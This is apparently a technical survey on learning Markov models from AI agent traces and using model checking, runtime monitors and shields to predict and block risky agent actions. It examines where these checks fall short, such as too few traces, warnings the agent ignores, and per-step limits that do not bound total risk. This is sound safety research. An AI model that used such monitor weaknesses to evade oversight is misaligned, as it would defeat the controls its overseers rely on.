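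The next tool is easy to observe, but it is a poor indicator of risk. Suppose an agent deletes its database next whether or not a backup exists. Knowing about the backup then doesn't help predict the next tool, so the tree may merge "start" and "backed-up", even though deleting is ten times as risky from "start". Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead predict whether the run eventually violates the requirement. That would separate the two states, but only if the log contains some violations.

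Koohestani and colleagues also plan to refine TriCEGAR's tree with counterexamples, though their prototype does not do so yet. In the method of Chadha and Viswanathan, a counterexample is spurious if the original model cannot reproduce it. TriCEGAR has no original model, so it would treat a counterexample as spurious if no logged run supports it. It would therefore treat a dangerous path that is possible but has never happened as a false alarm, and split states to remove it. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure guarantees nothing about executions outside the log.

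Clustering needs less human effort. TraceToChain describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then groups similar steps, choosing the number of groups by how much closer each step is to its own group than to the others. But steps with similar features can have very different consequences. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database may both be error-free calls to the same tool.

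### Letting a language model sort the steps

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied a penetration tester, an agent that tries to break into a computer to find its weaknesses. The agent ran on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and they tested it 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines, with up to 20 turns per run. The same model then proposed categories for the agent's commands and the machines' replies, merged categories with the same meaning, and labelled every step. A label might record that the agent checked its privileges and found something it could exploit.

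An algorithm called Alergia derives the model's states from the labelled traces. It arranges the traces in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ, and then merges points in the tree if what follows them looks statistically the same. Two steps with the same label can therefore remain separate states if they tend to have different outcomes. In a log of the database agent, if "delete" rarely loses data after "back up" but often does alone, Alergia could in principle detect the difference without anyone specifying that backups matter. The other four tools rely more on someone including the relevant history in the state.

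Finding such distinctions takes a lot of data. The model for one of the machines has 57 states, and 20 runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, an average of about seven per state. In the learned model for another machine, where an ordinary user may run any command as administrator, the agent exploits this weakness immediately after discovering it in 30% of cases and explores further in the rest. If the agent made that discovery once in each of the 20 runs, 30% means six runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 12% to 54%.

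To test whether the models contained useful knowledge, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to guide smaller language models. Without help, ministral-14b gained full control of a machine in 1 of 60 attempts. When the program tracked its progress through the learned chain and suggested one command at a time, it succeeded in 23 of 60. The same help raised the smaller ministral-8b from 3 successes to 17. How the advice was given mattered a great deal, since ministral-8b succeeded only once when it instead received the most common successful path in advance.

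These results are decent evidence that the learned chains capture something real about how to solve the tasks, but not that the probabilities are right, because a hint can be useful even if its probability is wrong. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues list verification with a probabilistic model checker as future work.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

Unsafe transitions are usually rare, so a log may well contain none. Suppose we have 24 traces of the database agent that backs up first. The agent attempted a backup from "start" 30 times, succeeding 24 times and failing 6 times, and all 24 deletions went well. Plain counting gives every transition into "lost" an estimated probability of 0. The graph search at the beginning of model checking then gives a risk of exactly 0, although the true risk is 0.01.

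Smoothing avoids such zeros by adding a small constant to every count. The formula that Wang and colleagues use is

P̂(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + α) / (n(s) + k(s) · α)

where n(s, s′) is the number of recorded transitions from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all transitions out of s, and k(s) is the number of next states that the rules of the domain permit. They set α to 1. Four states can follow "start" (itself, "backed-up", "done" and "lost"), so after 30 visits the unseen transition to "lost" gets a probability of 1/34, or about 2.9%. "Backed-up" has two permitted successors and 24 visits, so its unseen transition to "lost" gets 1/26, or about 3.8%.

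The risk x in the smoothed chain follows from the usual equation:

x = 1/34 + (25/34) · (1/26) + (7/34) · x

The solution is about 0.073. Plain counting therefore puts the risk at 0 and smoothing puts it at 7.3%, while the truth is 1%.

The 1/34 estimate depends only on the number of visits and the number of permitted successors, so a reckless agent that had been lucky 30 times would get the same figure. The true probability could be much higher than 2.9% and still be compatible with 30 uneventful visits. The estimate can also greatly exaggerate the danger for an agent that returns to the same state many times. At 1/34 per visit, an agent that passes through the state 20 times in a run would have a 45% chance of an accident that nobody has ever seen.

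Smoothing also relies on someone's judgment of which transitions are possible. In Wang and colleagues' method, an expert rules out transitions that make no sense, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision. Their formula gives a wrongly excluded transition a probability of 0 even if it appears in the log. Tran-Truong and Le instead smooth every transition, including those to success and failure. With five states and these two outcomes, a failure not seen in 30 visits to a state gets a probability of 1/37.

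Koohestani and colleagues treat unseen transitions as absent, without smoothing, because one purpose of their model is to detect unusual runs. Their program multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a run, or adds their logarithms, and raises an alarm if the result is far below the scores of earlier runs of the same length. A step that has never occurred before has probability 0 and should stand out. But a zero is dangerous when estimating risk, because it treats an accident that has not happened yet as impossible.

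The paper tests the detector on traces generated by randomising file operations, not on a language model's decisions. The detector flagged runs of unusual length and runs with unusual proportions of reads and writes. It also raised many false alarms about the proportions, which the paper attributes to states that lump together too many different patterns. The paper does not give the rates.

### The best policy is not the observed agent

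AgentGuard and TriCEGAR record each tool call as an action, so they can learn an MDP instead of a Markov chain. They estimate the probability that using tool a in state s leads to s′ by dividing the number of times this happened by the number of times the agent used a in s. This separates a tool's effects from how often the agent chooses it, but it also makes the results easy to misread.

A model checker computes the maximum probability of success in an MDP, Pmax, over all policies, so Pmax is the probability that an agent succeeds if it always chooses its tools in the best possible way. Koohestani treats it as the likelihood that RepairAgent will fix the bug. In his example, after RepairAgent forms a hypothesis, it searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar calls 25% of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fix eventually follows 20% of the code-base searches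 and 60% of the searches for similar calls. The observed agent then succeeds with probability 0.75 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.3, but Pmax is 0.6.

Another of his queries, `Pmax=? [ G !"write_fix" ]`, is meant to show the probability that the agent never writes a fix. If the learned MDP allows the agent to keep reading and searching indefinitely, some policy does so forever, and the answer is 1 even if the agent wrote a fix in every recorded run.

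Koohestani and colleagues describe the maximum and minimum more carefully, as limits on what different ways of choosing tools could achieve. But their prototype supports only two queries, the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, and both assume the most favourable choices. A monitor that uses the lowest probability of failure won't warn until that probability is too high even with the best possible choices. A cautious safety monitor would use the highest probability of failure instead.

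Small counts make the maximum even more optimistic. If the agent used a tool only once in some state and it happened to work, unsmoothed counting gives the tool a success probability of 1 in that state, and the best policy will rely on it.

The engineer can also describe the observed agent by counting how often it chose each tool in each state, then averaging the MDP's transition probabilities over the tools, weighted by those frequencies. The result is the agent's induced chain. The MDP is still useful for questions about other agents with the same tools, as long as the log records enough uses of each tool.

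### How many traces are enough

If an agent completes 30 independent runs without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is at most about 9.5%. An agent that fails with probability p completes 30 such runs with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.095. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the agent would have to complete 2,995 such runs.

For a learned chain the calculation is harder, because errors in many transition probabilities combine into an error in the final risk. Wang and colleagues use a PAC bound, which stands for "probably approximately correct". If p is the true probability of staying safe and p̂ is the one computed from the learned chain, the bound has the form

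Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

They set the error ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which means a confidence of 95%. Their algorithm keeps collecting traces until the number of recorded transitions out of each state is at least

(1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · c

Here |S| is the number of states. The factor c depends on how evenly the visits to a state divide among its successors, and at ε = 0.1 it lies between about 0.06 and 0.25. B is a conditioning number that measures how much an error in one transition can be magnified in the final probability.

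An invented example shows how errors grow. In each control cycle, a car stays in its current state with probability 0.999, crashes with probability 0.0005 and arrives safely with probability 0.0005, so it crashes in half of all runs. If the crash probability estimated from the log is 0.0001 too high, the learned risk is 0.0006/0.0011, or about 0.545. That risk is about 0.045 too high, an error some 450 times as large as the one in the estimate.

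With eight states and B equal to 1, the formula requires at most about 350 visits to each state. The requirement grows with the square of B, so B = 10 raises it to about 35,000. Wang and colleagues measured values of B between 1 and 481 for household tasks, which mostly move forward from one stage to the next. For driving, they found values of 10 million to 100 million, because the car's states often lead back to themselves.

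They put the requirement at 530 to 100,000 traces for the household tasks. The upper figure may be too low. With B = 481, the formula gives a minimum of 15 million visits to every state, and 100,000 traces would contain that many only if each trace visited every state about 150 times.

The full bound is not achievable for driving, so Wang and colleagues drop the smoothing and accept a weaker guarantee. It covers only the probability of reaching an unsafe state, not every requirement on the chain, and it assumes that transitions missing from the log are impossible. For this guarantee, 185 to 1,016 traces are enough.

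A much simpler calculation also gives 185. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, estimating a failure rate to within ε by counting failures takes ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent runs. With the same ε and δ this is 184.4, which rounds up to 185. The learned chain therefore saves no runs compared with plain testing when estimating the overall risk, but it also gives an estimate for each state along the way, which a program needs to step in before something goes wrong.

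The study used 30 traces for each task or scenario. By the same formula, 30 independent runs estimate a failure rate only to within about 0.25. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 is well below what certification needs, and say they wanted to find out whether the warnings are useful with a realistic amount of data. That is a reasonable question, and an experiment can answer it without a PAC bound.

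In one left-turn scenario, the learned model gives a slow car a collision risk of 47.15% when no vehicle with priority is ahead of it and 56.78% when one is. Wang and colleagues call such figures well calibrated, but they do not compare them with how often collisions followed. If 47% were a share of 30 runs, its margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points, nearly twice the difference between the two risks.

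The household runs may also provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. The robot's language model was GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, so its answers probably varied little. If 30 runs of a task are nearly identical, treating them as independent makes every limit in this part of the calculation too optimistic.

All these bounds compare the learned chain with a true chain over the same states. As Wang and colleagues point out, the bounds do not cover the error from choosing states that leave out something that matters. Collecting more traces does not reduce that error.

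### Testing whether the model fits

Tran-Truong and Le built checks for that problem into TraceToChain. Before anyone uses a learned chain, it has to pass two tests.

One test looks for memory. The program fits a second model, in which the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. This larger model always fits the log at least as well, so the program applies the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which charges for every additional parameter:

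ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free parameters in the two models, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to the log. If the result is positive, the simpler model is good enough.

The penalty for extra parameters is large. With five states and two outcomes, the simple model has 30 free parameters and the larger one about 150, so the larger model must improve the log-likelihood by more than 120 to be preferred. If the log contains only 300 transitions, the larger model must make the average transition about one and a half times as probable, which requires a very strong dependence on the past. An agent with a moderate amount of memory could therefore pass this test just because the log is short.

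The other test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts. The program uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, and rejects the chain if the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

Tran-Truong and Le tried the tests on artificial logs generated by known processes. The tests accepted all 30 logs, of 300 traces each, that came from an ordinary Markov chain. Another 15 logs came from a process whose next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. The timing test accepted all 15, but the AIC test rejected them all. An engineer who only checks that a learned model predicts the right completion times could therefore miss that the agent's behaviour depends on earlier states.

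They also propose a simple check for differences hidden in an average. If all runs follow the same chain and succeed with probability R, k independent runs all succeed with probability Rᵏ. If instead half of the tasks always succeed and the other half always fail, R is 0.5, but two runs of the same task both succeed half of the time, not a quarter. A gap like this shows that the runs share a condition that the chain leaves out, such as task difficulty. This matters for safety because an average risk of 1% could mean that one task in a hundred ends in disaster every time.

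The main experiment tests the whole procedure on held-out runs. For each of seven agent designs, Tran-Truong and Le generated 400 traces, built a chain from 200 of them and used the other 200 to check its predictions of the probability of success within each number of steps up to 50. The largest difference between prediction and observation was 0.053, with a median of 0.048 over the seven designs, and all seven chains passed the tests. Much closer agreement could not be expected, since sampling 200 runs already gives an observed rate a standard error of up to 0.035.

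However, these traces are synthetic. Tran-Truong and Le drew them from Markov chains that imitate a published classification of agent failures, and then added noise. The seven designs are named after well-known ways of building agents, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but none of the traces came from running an agent. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from traces that one generated. Tran-Truong and Le say explicitly that they have not established whether the behaviour of a real agent is close enough to a Markov chain.

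Even an error of 0.053 would be too large for many safety requirements. A model with errors of that size is accurate enough to predict that an agent succeeds in about 70% of its tasks, but not to show that the risk of losing data is below 1%.

The next targets Tran-Truong and Le name are real traces from SWE-bench, where agents fix actual software bugs, and τ-bench, where agents use tools to serve simulated customers. Both sets still need a stable way to describe each step before the same test can run on them. None of the five studies compares a learned model's probabilities with fresh, undisturbed runs of a real language-model agent.

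## Experiments that act on the predicted risk

A learned model with rough probabilities may still be worth using if it makes an agent safer, and an experiment can test directly whether it does. Before deployment, a program computes the risk of every state in the model and stores the results in a table. During a run, the program observes the agent and its surroundings, matches them to a state in the model, and looks up that state's risk. If the risk is too high, the program blocks the next action, stops the run or issues a warning.

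Looking up a stored table takes negligible time compared with the time a language model needs to choose an action. ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang and colleagues built on their learned chains, took about 430 milliseconds per decision when it ran the model checker every time. With a stored table, it took 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states.

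The table can hold either of two risks. ProbGuard uses the risk computed on the induced chain, which is the risk if the agent carries on as usual. Shields normally use the minimum risk in the MDP, which is the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. For the database agent that deletes with probability 0.25, the risk in "start" is 0.0365 on the chain but 0 in the MDP, because the agent could still wait forever. A monitor that used the chain with a limit of 0.03 would intervene before this agent had done anything.

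### Blocking a single action

A shield is a component, computed from a model, that blocks actions whose risk is too high. The usual definition of the risk of action a in state s is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′)

where m(s′) is the minimum risk from the next state s′. The formula therefore gives the probability of disaster if the agent takes action a once and then behaves as safely as it can. With a limit of 0.05, the shield for the database agent looks like this:

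| State | Action | Risk | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | delete | 0.1 | blocks |
| start | back up | 0.8 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.008 | allows |
| start | wait | 0 | allows |
| backed-up | delete | 0.01 | allows |

For the agent that deletes with probability 0.25, the shield lowers the risk from 0.0365 to 0.01 without retraining, as long as it replaces each blocked deletion with a backup. If it replaced them with waiting, an agent that always tried to delete at once would stay in "start" forever. A limit as low as 0.005 keeps every agent in "start", because the shield then blocks backing up as well, leaving only waiting.

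A shield compares the actions available in a state, so it needs an MDP. ProbGuard has only a Markov chain, so it can identify risky states but not the actions that would reduce the risk, and its responses are therefore cruder.

### Stopping or warning a household agent

Wang and colleagues tested two responses on a GPT-4o-mini agent that does simulated household tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. When the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. A higher threshold is therefore stricter. The warning includes the safety rule, the current state, the transition that makes the predicted probability low, and that transition's probability.

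The results below are from the latest version of the study, for the ASE 2026 software engineering conference. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 0% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 22% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 38% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 74% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 87% |
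| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 38% |

Under the strictest stopping rule, the monitor switched the agent off in about 87% of runs, before they became unsafe or completed the task. This prevented most of the unsafe runs but also more than four-fifths of the successful ones.

Halting runs at random also reduces the number of unsafe ones, so random halting is a useful baseline for these figures. If a monitor stopped runs at random until only 2.60% of all runs ended unsafely, about 3.8% would still be completed. With ProbGuard, 10.42% were completed, so its predictions contain information about which runs are dangerous. The advantage is smaller at the loosest threshold, where 49% of runs were completed with ProbGuard and about 43% would be with random halting. Wang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

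The threshold of 0.9 was probably too strict for models learned from so little data. Smoothing alone put the database agent's risk at 7.3% instead of 1%, which would leave that agent just above the threshold before its first step.

Warning the agent worked much better than stopping it. The warning cut the unsafe rate by about 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. It lost about 0.4 completed runs for each unsafe run it prevented, compared with 1.3 for stopping at the same threshold. After a warning, the agent can turn off the stove and carry on, which it can't do once it has been stopped. But the agent can also ignore the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

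A warning also changes the behaviour that the model describes. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from runs without warnings, so its probabilities no longer apply once the agent has read a warning. The 14.07% could therefore be measured only by experiment, not predicted from the chain.

This is fairly good evidence that the warnings help this agent with these tasks, but it is little evidence about rare failures. Most of the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/192, so the 2.60% probably means five unsafe runs out of 192. If those runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. The experiment could not distinguish a monitor that misses one disaster in a thousand runs from one that misses none.

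The results don't extend to new tasks either. Each chain came from 30 earlier runs of one task, and the monitor then used it on that same task, so it would have no table to look up for a new one. GPT-4o-mini is also old and small by 2026 standards. A stronger agent might respond better to warnings, or be unsafe in ways that these states don't capture.

ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens on average than AgentSpec, a monitor that checks each action against hand-written rules, because ProbGuard rejects bad plans earlier. The table of results has no unsafe or completion rates for AgentSpec, so the comparison doesn't show which monitor prevents more unsafe behaviour or lets agents complete more tasks.

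### Warnings and false alarms on the road

The second experiment used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and has no language model. Wang and colleagues ran it in a simulator on seven scenarios that end in a collision or a traffic violation. They measured how long before each collision or violation ProbGuard's predicted probability of staying safe first dropped below the threshold. They also ran ProbGuard on safe drives from six other scenarios to count false alarms.

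The comparison was with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far quantities such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. The table shows how many seconds of warning each monitor gave, with REDriver at the strictest of its three settings.

| Scenario | ProbGuard, 0.3 | ProbGuard, 0.5 | ProbGuard, 0.7 | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
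| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** | not reported |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive at that threshold, so its alarms could not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. At 0.5 the false-alarm rate was still 75%, so the monitor was usable only at 0.3.

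At a threshold of 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the seven warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the car broke the rule. Three of them came less than a second before. Each risk calculation took about 0.1 seconds in the driving experiment, so the 0.01-second warning would come only after the car had broken the rule. Wang and colleagues suggest saving time by running the monitor only every half-second to second, which could make the 0.34- and 0.77-second warnings too late as well.

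The comparison with REDriver is also close. ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier in two scenarios, REDriver at its strictest setting warned earlier in three, and they tied in the other two. Without REDriver's false-alarm rate, we can't tell which monitor is better.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence too. If the six scenarios were six safe drives, a monitor that raises false alarms on 39% of safe drives would still have a 5% chance of raising none. The experiment also measured only the timing of the alarms, and did not test whether the car could have used them to avoid a collision.

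### Why a limit on each step may not limit the total

A shield interferes less than a monitor that stops the whole run. Keeping the risk of every action below 0.05 does not necessarily keep the risk of the whole run below 0.05, although the shield's calculation looks more rigorous than the monitor's.

An example from Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, shows why. An agent has three steps left, and the last carries an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or a shortcut with a 10% risk of its own. Taking either shortcut and then playing safe has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 allows each one. But an agent that takes both has a risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the limit.

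The error arises because the shield assumes at every step that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current action, and the agent never does. The same error occurs in the database example if the limit is 0.009. The calculated risk of backing up is only 0.008, because it is based on the agent waiting forever if the backup fails. An agent that instead keeps trying until a backup works has a total risk of 0.01.

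In the three-step example, the second shortcut is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first. A shield that limits the total risk must therefore record the agent's earlier actions. That record alone is not enough, because the total risk also depends on what the agent would have done in other runs, which the shield cannot observe.

Suppose a coin toss gives the agent one of two databases to delete. The agent can delete it carefully, with no risk, or carelessly, with certain loss of data, and the limit on the total risk of data loss is 0.5. An agent that is careless with only one of the databases has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. An agent that is careless with both always loses data. If the shield allows careless deletion of both databases, it doesn't stop the agent that always loses data. If it blocks careless deletion of either one, it interferes with an agent that is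 careless only with that database and so was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues use this structure to prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP on which no shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with an acceptable policy. The conflict disappears if the limit is 0. The classical shield, designed for that case, blocks every action that raises the minimum risk. It guarantees safety and never interferes with an agent that was already safe.

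### Shields that guarantee the total

Since no shield can do both, Heck and colleagues built several that give up part of one property.

Their optimistic shield gives the agent an allowance equal to the limit minus the minimum risk. Each risky choice uses up some of it, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. In the three-step example, the allowance is 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 and the second would use another 0.081, so the shield blocks the second. This shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it relies on the agent acting safely in all the runs it does not observe. In the two-database example, it would allow careless deletion of both, since each deletion uses exactly the allowance of 0.5.

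The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for those other runs. It guarantees that the limit is met, but in the experiments it allowed only the same actions as the classical shield.

The most useful shields in the study learn which choices to allow. The program starts with the classical shield and a log of choices that the agent tried to make. It adds these choices to the allowed set one at a time, each time computing the highest total risk of any policy that the enlarged set permits. It keeps the choice if that risk is within the limit and removes it otherwise. In the example with two databases, if the log begins with careless deletion of the first, the shield allows that choice and from then on rejects careless deletion of the second, so which one it allows depends on the order of the log.

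An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each run. It must not update during a run, because an agent that received the first database could then be allowed to handle it carelessly, and so could an agent that received the second. The total risk would be 1 even though each update looked safe.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated environments with 15 to about 87,000 states: a slippery corridor, a battery-powered device, and two versions of a drone delivery. They tested three agents (greedy for reward, timid and random) with three limits for each environment, for a total of 36 combinations. The table shows four of them, all with the greedy agent. Each cell gives the risk of disaster, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

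| Environment and limit | No shield | Classical | Step-by-step limit | Learned from a log | Learned online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
| Battery, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.050, 85% | 0.047, 84% |
| Small drone map, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% | 0.160, 54% |
| Large drone map, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% | 0.197, 73% |

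The step-by-step shield in this comparison blocks any action that raises the minimum risk by more than a fixed amount. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and it often blocked either nothing or as much as the classical shield. On the large drone map, it had a lower risk and interfered less than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

The learned shields always stayed within the limit, as the proofs guarantee, and usually allowed more choices than any other safe shield, though sometimes their advantage was tiny. For the random agent on the small drone map, the shield learned from a log and the classical shield both allowed 72.2% of choices.

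These shields are practical to run. The slowest handled about 700 decisions a second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. However, they need data to build, and most came close to their final share of allowed choices after about 40,000 construction steps. Running that many steps is easy in a simulator but would take a long time with an agent that makes one decision every few seconds.

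The share of allowed choices measures how much a shield interferes, not whether the drone delivers its package. An agent might complete its task despite frequent corrections, or fail because of a single one. Heck and colleagues also replace a blocked choice with an action that keeps the risk at its minimum. In the database example that would mean waiting, so an agent that kept trying to delete at once would again stay in "start" forever.

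The guarantee assumes that the MDP is fully known. If an engineer computed one of these shields from a learned model, the limit would hold in the model but not necessarily for the real agent.

### Explaining why a shield blocked an action

A shield is usually a large table of states and allowed actions, and a person who reads it can't see why it blocks something. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into short decision trees. Their method gives three kinds of explanation:

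- One tree sorts all states into four categories. In a safe state every action is within the limit. In a critical state only some are, and in a dangerous state none are, so the shield allows just the least risky action. In an unsafe state the violation has already happened.
- A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in a group of similar states, and why.
- For a blocked action, a third tree shows the most probable runs that lead from it to an unsafe state. The program adds runs until their total probability reaches the limit.

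For the database agent with a limit of 0.05, the first tree would need to test little more than whether a backup exists. If none exists, "start" is critical, and a single run (delete, then lose data, with probability 0.1) explains why the shield blocks deletion there. The third kind of tree is thus a counterexample like those model checkers produce, computed for a single action instead of a whole policy.

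In a simulated three-lane highway where the car could change speed, the shield had 232,216 entries. A single exact decision tree for it had 555 nodes. Splitting the explanation reduced this to a first-level tree of 57 nodes and second-level trees averaging 45. Most of the reduction came from using a decision tree, not from splitting it. For a simpler three-lane highway, the single tree had only 18 nodes and the first-level tree had 17.

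The trees classify every state of the model correctly. Their small size depends partly on tests that a person supplied. On a Frozen Lake map, for instance, the program could test the distance to the nearest hole as well as the agent's coordinates.

Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and left a user study for later. A tree of 57 nodes is easier to read than a table of 232,216 entries, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps people predict what the shield will do or notice a mistake in the model. An explanation also has the same weaknesses as the shield it describes. In the highway experiment and another with an aircraft on a taxiway, the risk limit was 0, so checking each step was enough. On Frozen Lake the limit was 0.075 for each action, so the agent's total risk could exceed 0.075, and none of the trees would show that.

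### Risk checks for agents that use tools

Shields like these need a complete MDP, which nobody has for an agent that works with files, email and a command line. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead starts from what the agent has done so far in the current run. Before each tool call, the monitor computes the highest probability that the call would break a policy, and blocks the call if this exceeds a limit. It does this using rules that derive facts from other facts, written in the logic language Datalog, rather than an MDP.

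In the main example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends everything to an outside company. A classifier gives file A a 0.9 probability of containing sensitive data and file B a 0.2 probability. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if file B contains any, or if file A does and the redaction fails.

If the three facts are independent, file A leaks with probability 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272. But they may not be independent. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If company policy blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence lets the email through and the worst-case monitor blocks it.

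The gap can be much larger. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool twice. If the failures are independent, both attempts fail with probability 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. If the tool misses the same kind of data every time, the probability is still 0.1. A Markov chain that doesn't record why the first attempt failed incorrectly treats the failures as independent, as the database model does when backups fail because the disk is full.

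Finding the exact worst case means choosing a probability for every combination of facts, and n yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ combinations. To save time, the monitor tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. It requires these probabilities to satisfy conditions that hold for any real distribution, then finds the highest risk the conditions permit. Some sets of numbers meet the conditions without matching any real distribution, so the computed risk can be higher than the exact worst case, but never lower.

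Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on recorded agent runs, 197 from a set of command-line tasks called Intercode and 377 from a safety benchmark called ATBench. They compared it with three other methods. Praline also computes a worst-case bound but uses slower solvers. The Monte Carlo method assumes independence and draws 10,000 random samples. The deterministic method turns each probability into a yes or no before applying the rules. The table shows the Intercode results for a limit of 0.2.

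| Method | Share of risky actions that it blocked | Share of blocked actions that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Monte Carlo | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Deterministic | 0.716 | 0.986 |

The paper calls these two shares security and utility. Assuming independence let 40% of the risky actions through. The new method was also faster than Praline on the agent runs, averaging 0.22 seconds against 1.02 on Intercode and 0.30 against 7.23 on ATBench. It was slower on a separate set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software, at 1.93 seconds against 0.33.

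"Risky" means that the exact worst-case probability was above the limit, not that any data leaked. A method that never underestimates the worst case must block every such action, so the first column only confirms the proof. The second column is the experimental result, because the method could have blocked many harmless actions and did not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues needed the exact answer for comparison, so they could check this only on small runs, with at most 12 input facts and rules.

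The probabilities of sensitive data and failed redactions were random numbers, and the experimenters added a data-sharing step to the end of the Intercode runs, which had none. They never let a live agent continue after a block to see whether it could still finish its task, so the paper's "utility" is a different quantity from the completion rate in the household experiment.

Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. If two files each have a 0.2 probability of being sensitive, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.36 if they are independent, but only 0.2 if they are copies of the same document. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all the input files in a run were positively correlated, only 61% of the actions that the Monte Carlo method blocked were risky, compared with 98% for the new method, which can account for the correlation.

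Without that information, the worst case becomes too pessimistic to use as runs get longer. If an agent has combined 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the probability that at least one is sensitive reaches 1, while assuming independence would give 0.64. The monitor would then block every outgoing message that used those files. The agent could ask a person for approval instead, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests.

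The monitor also needs a rule for what each tool does to sensitive data. This rule is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but nobody can write one in advance for the scripts that many agents now write and run themselves.

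## Case studies of robots and vehicles

An engineer can write down most of what a drone or car might do next, because the machine has few controls and obeys known physics. Researchers have therefore built explicit Markov models of many robots and vehicles. The probabilities in these models usually come from a simulator, so the computed risk is often a prediction about the simulator rather than a physical machine.

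### A search aircraft with a fixed controller

In *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM*, Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues modelled a small unmanned aircraft that searches an arena square by square, grabs the objects it finds and carries each one to a deposit site. The aircraft may drop an object on the way, run low on battery, or make an emergency landing after an internal fault.

Each state records the aircraft's position, its battery charge, the time elapsed, the number of objects still to find, the square to return to after an interruption, and one of 17 modes, such as searching or descending. The controller is fixed. During a search, for example, the aircraft continues if its charge is above a threshold and otherwise returns to base. The probabilities and durations came from small simulations of individual actions, such as positioning the aircraft above an object.

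PRISM needs whole numbers for the durations, so the model allows each one to be rounded up or down. This leaves a choice open at every step, and the results are ranges. For a mission with three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had 116,191,709 states and gave these probabilities:

- The aircraft completes the mission: 0.679 to 0.761.
- It searches the arena but misses an object: 0.181 to 0.262.
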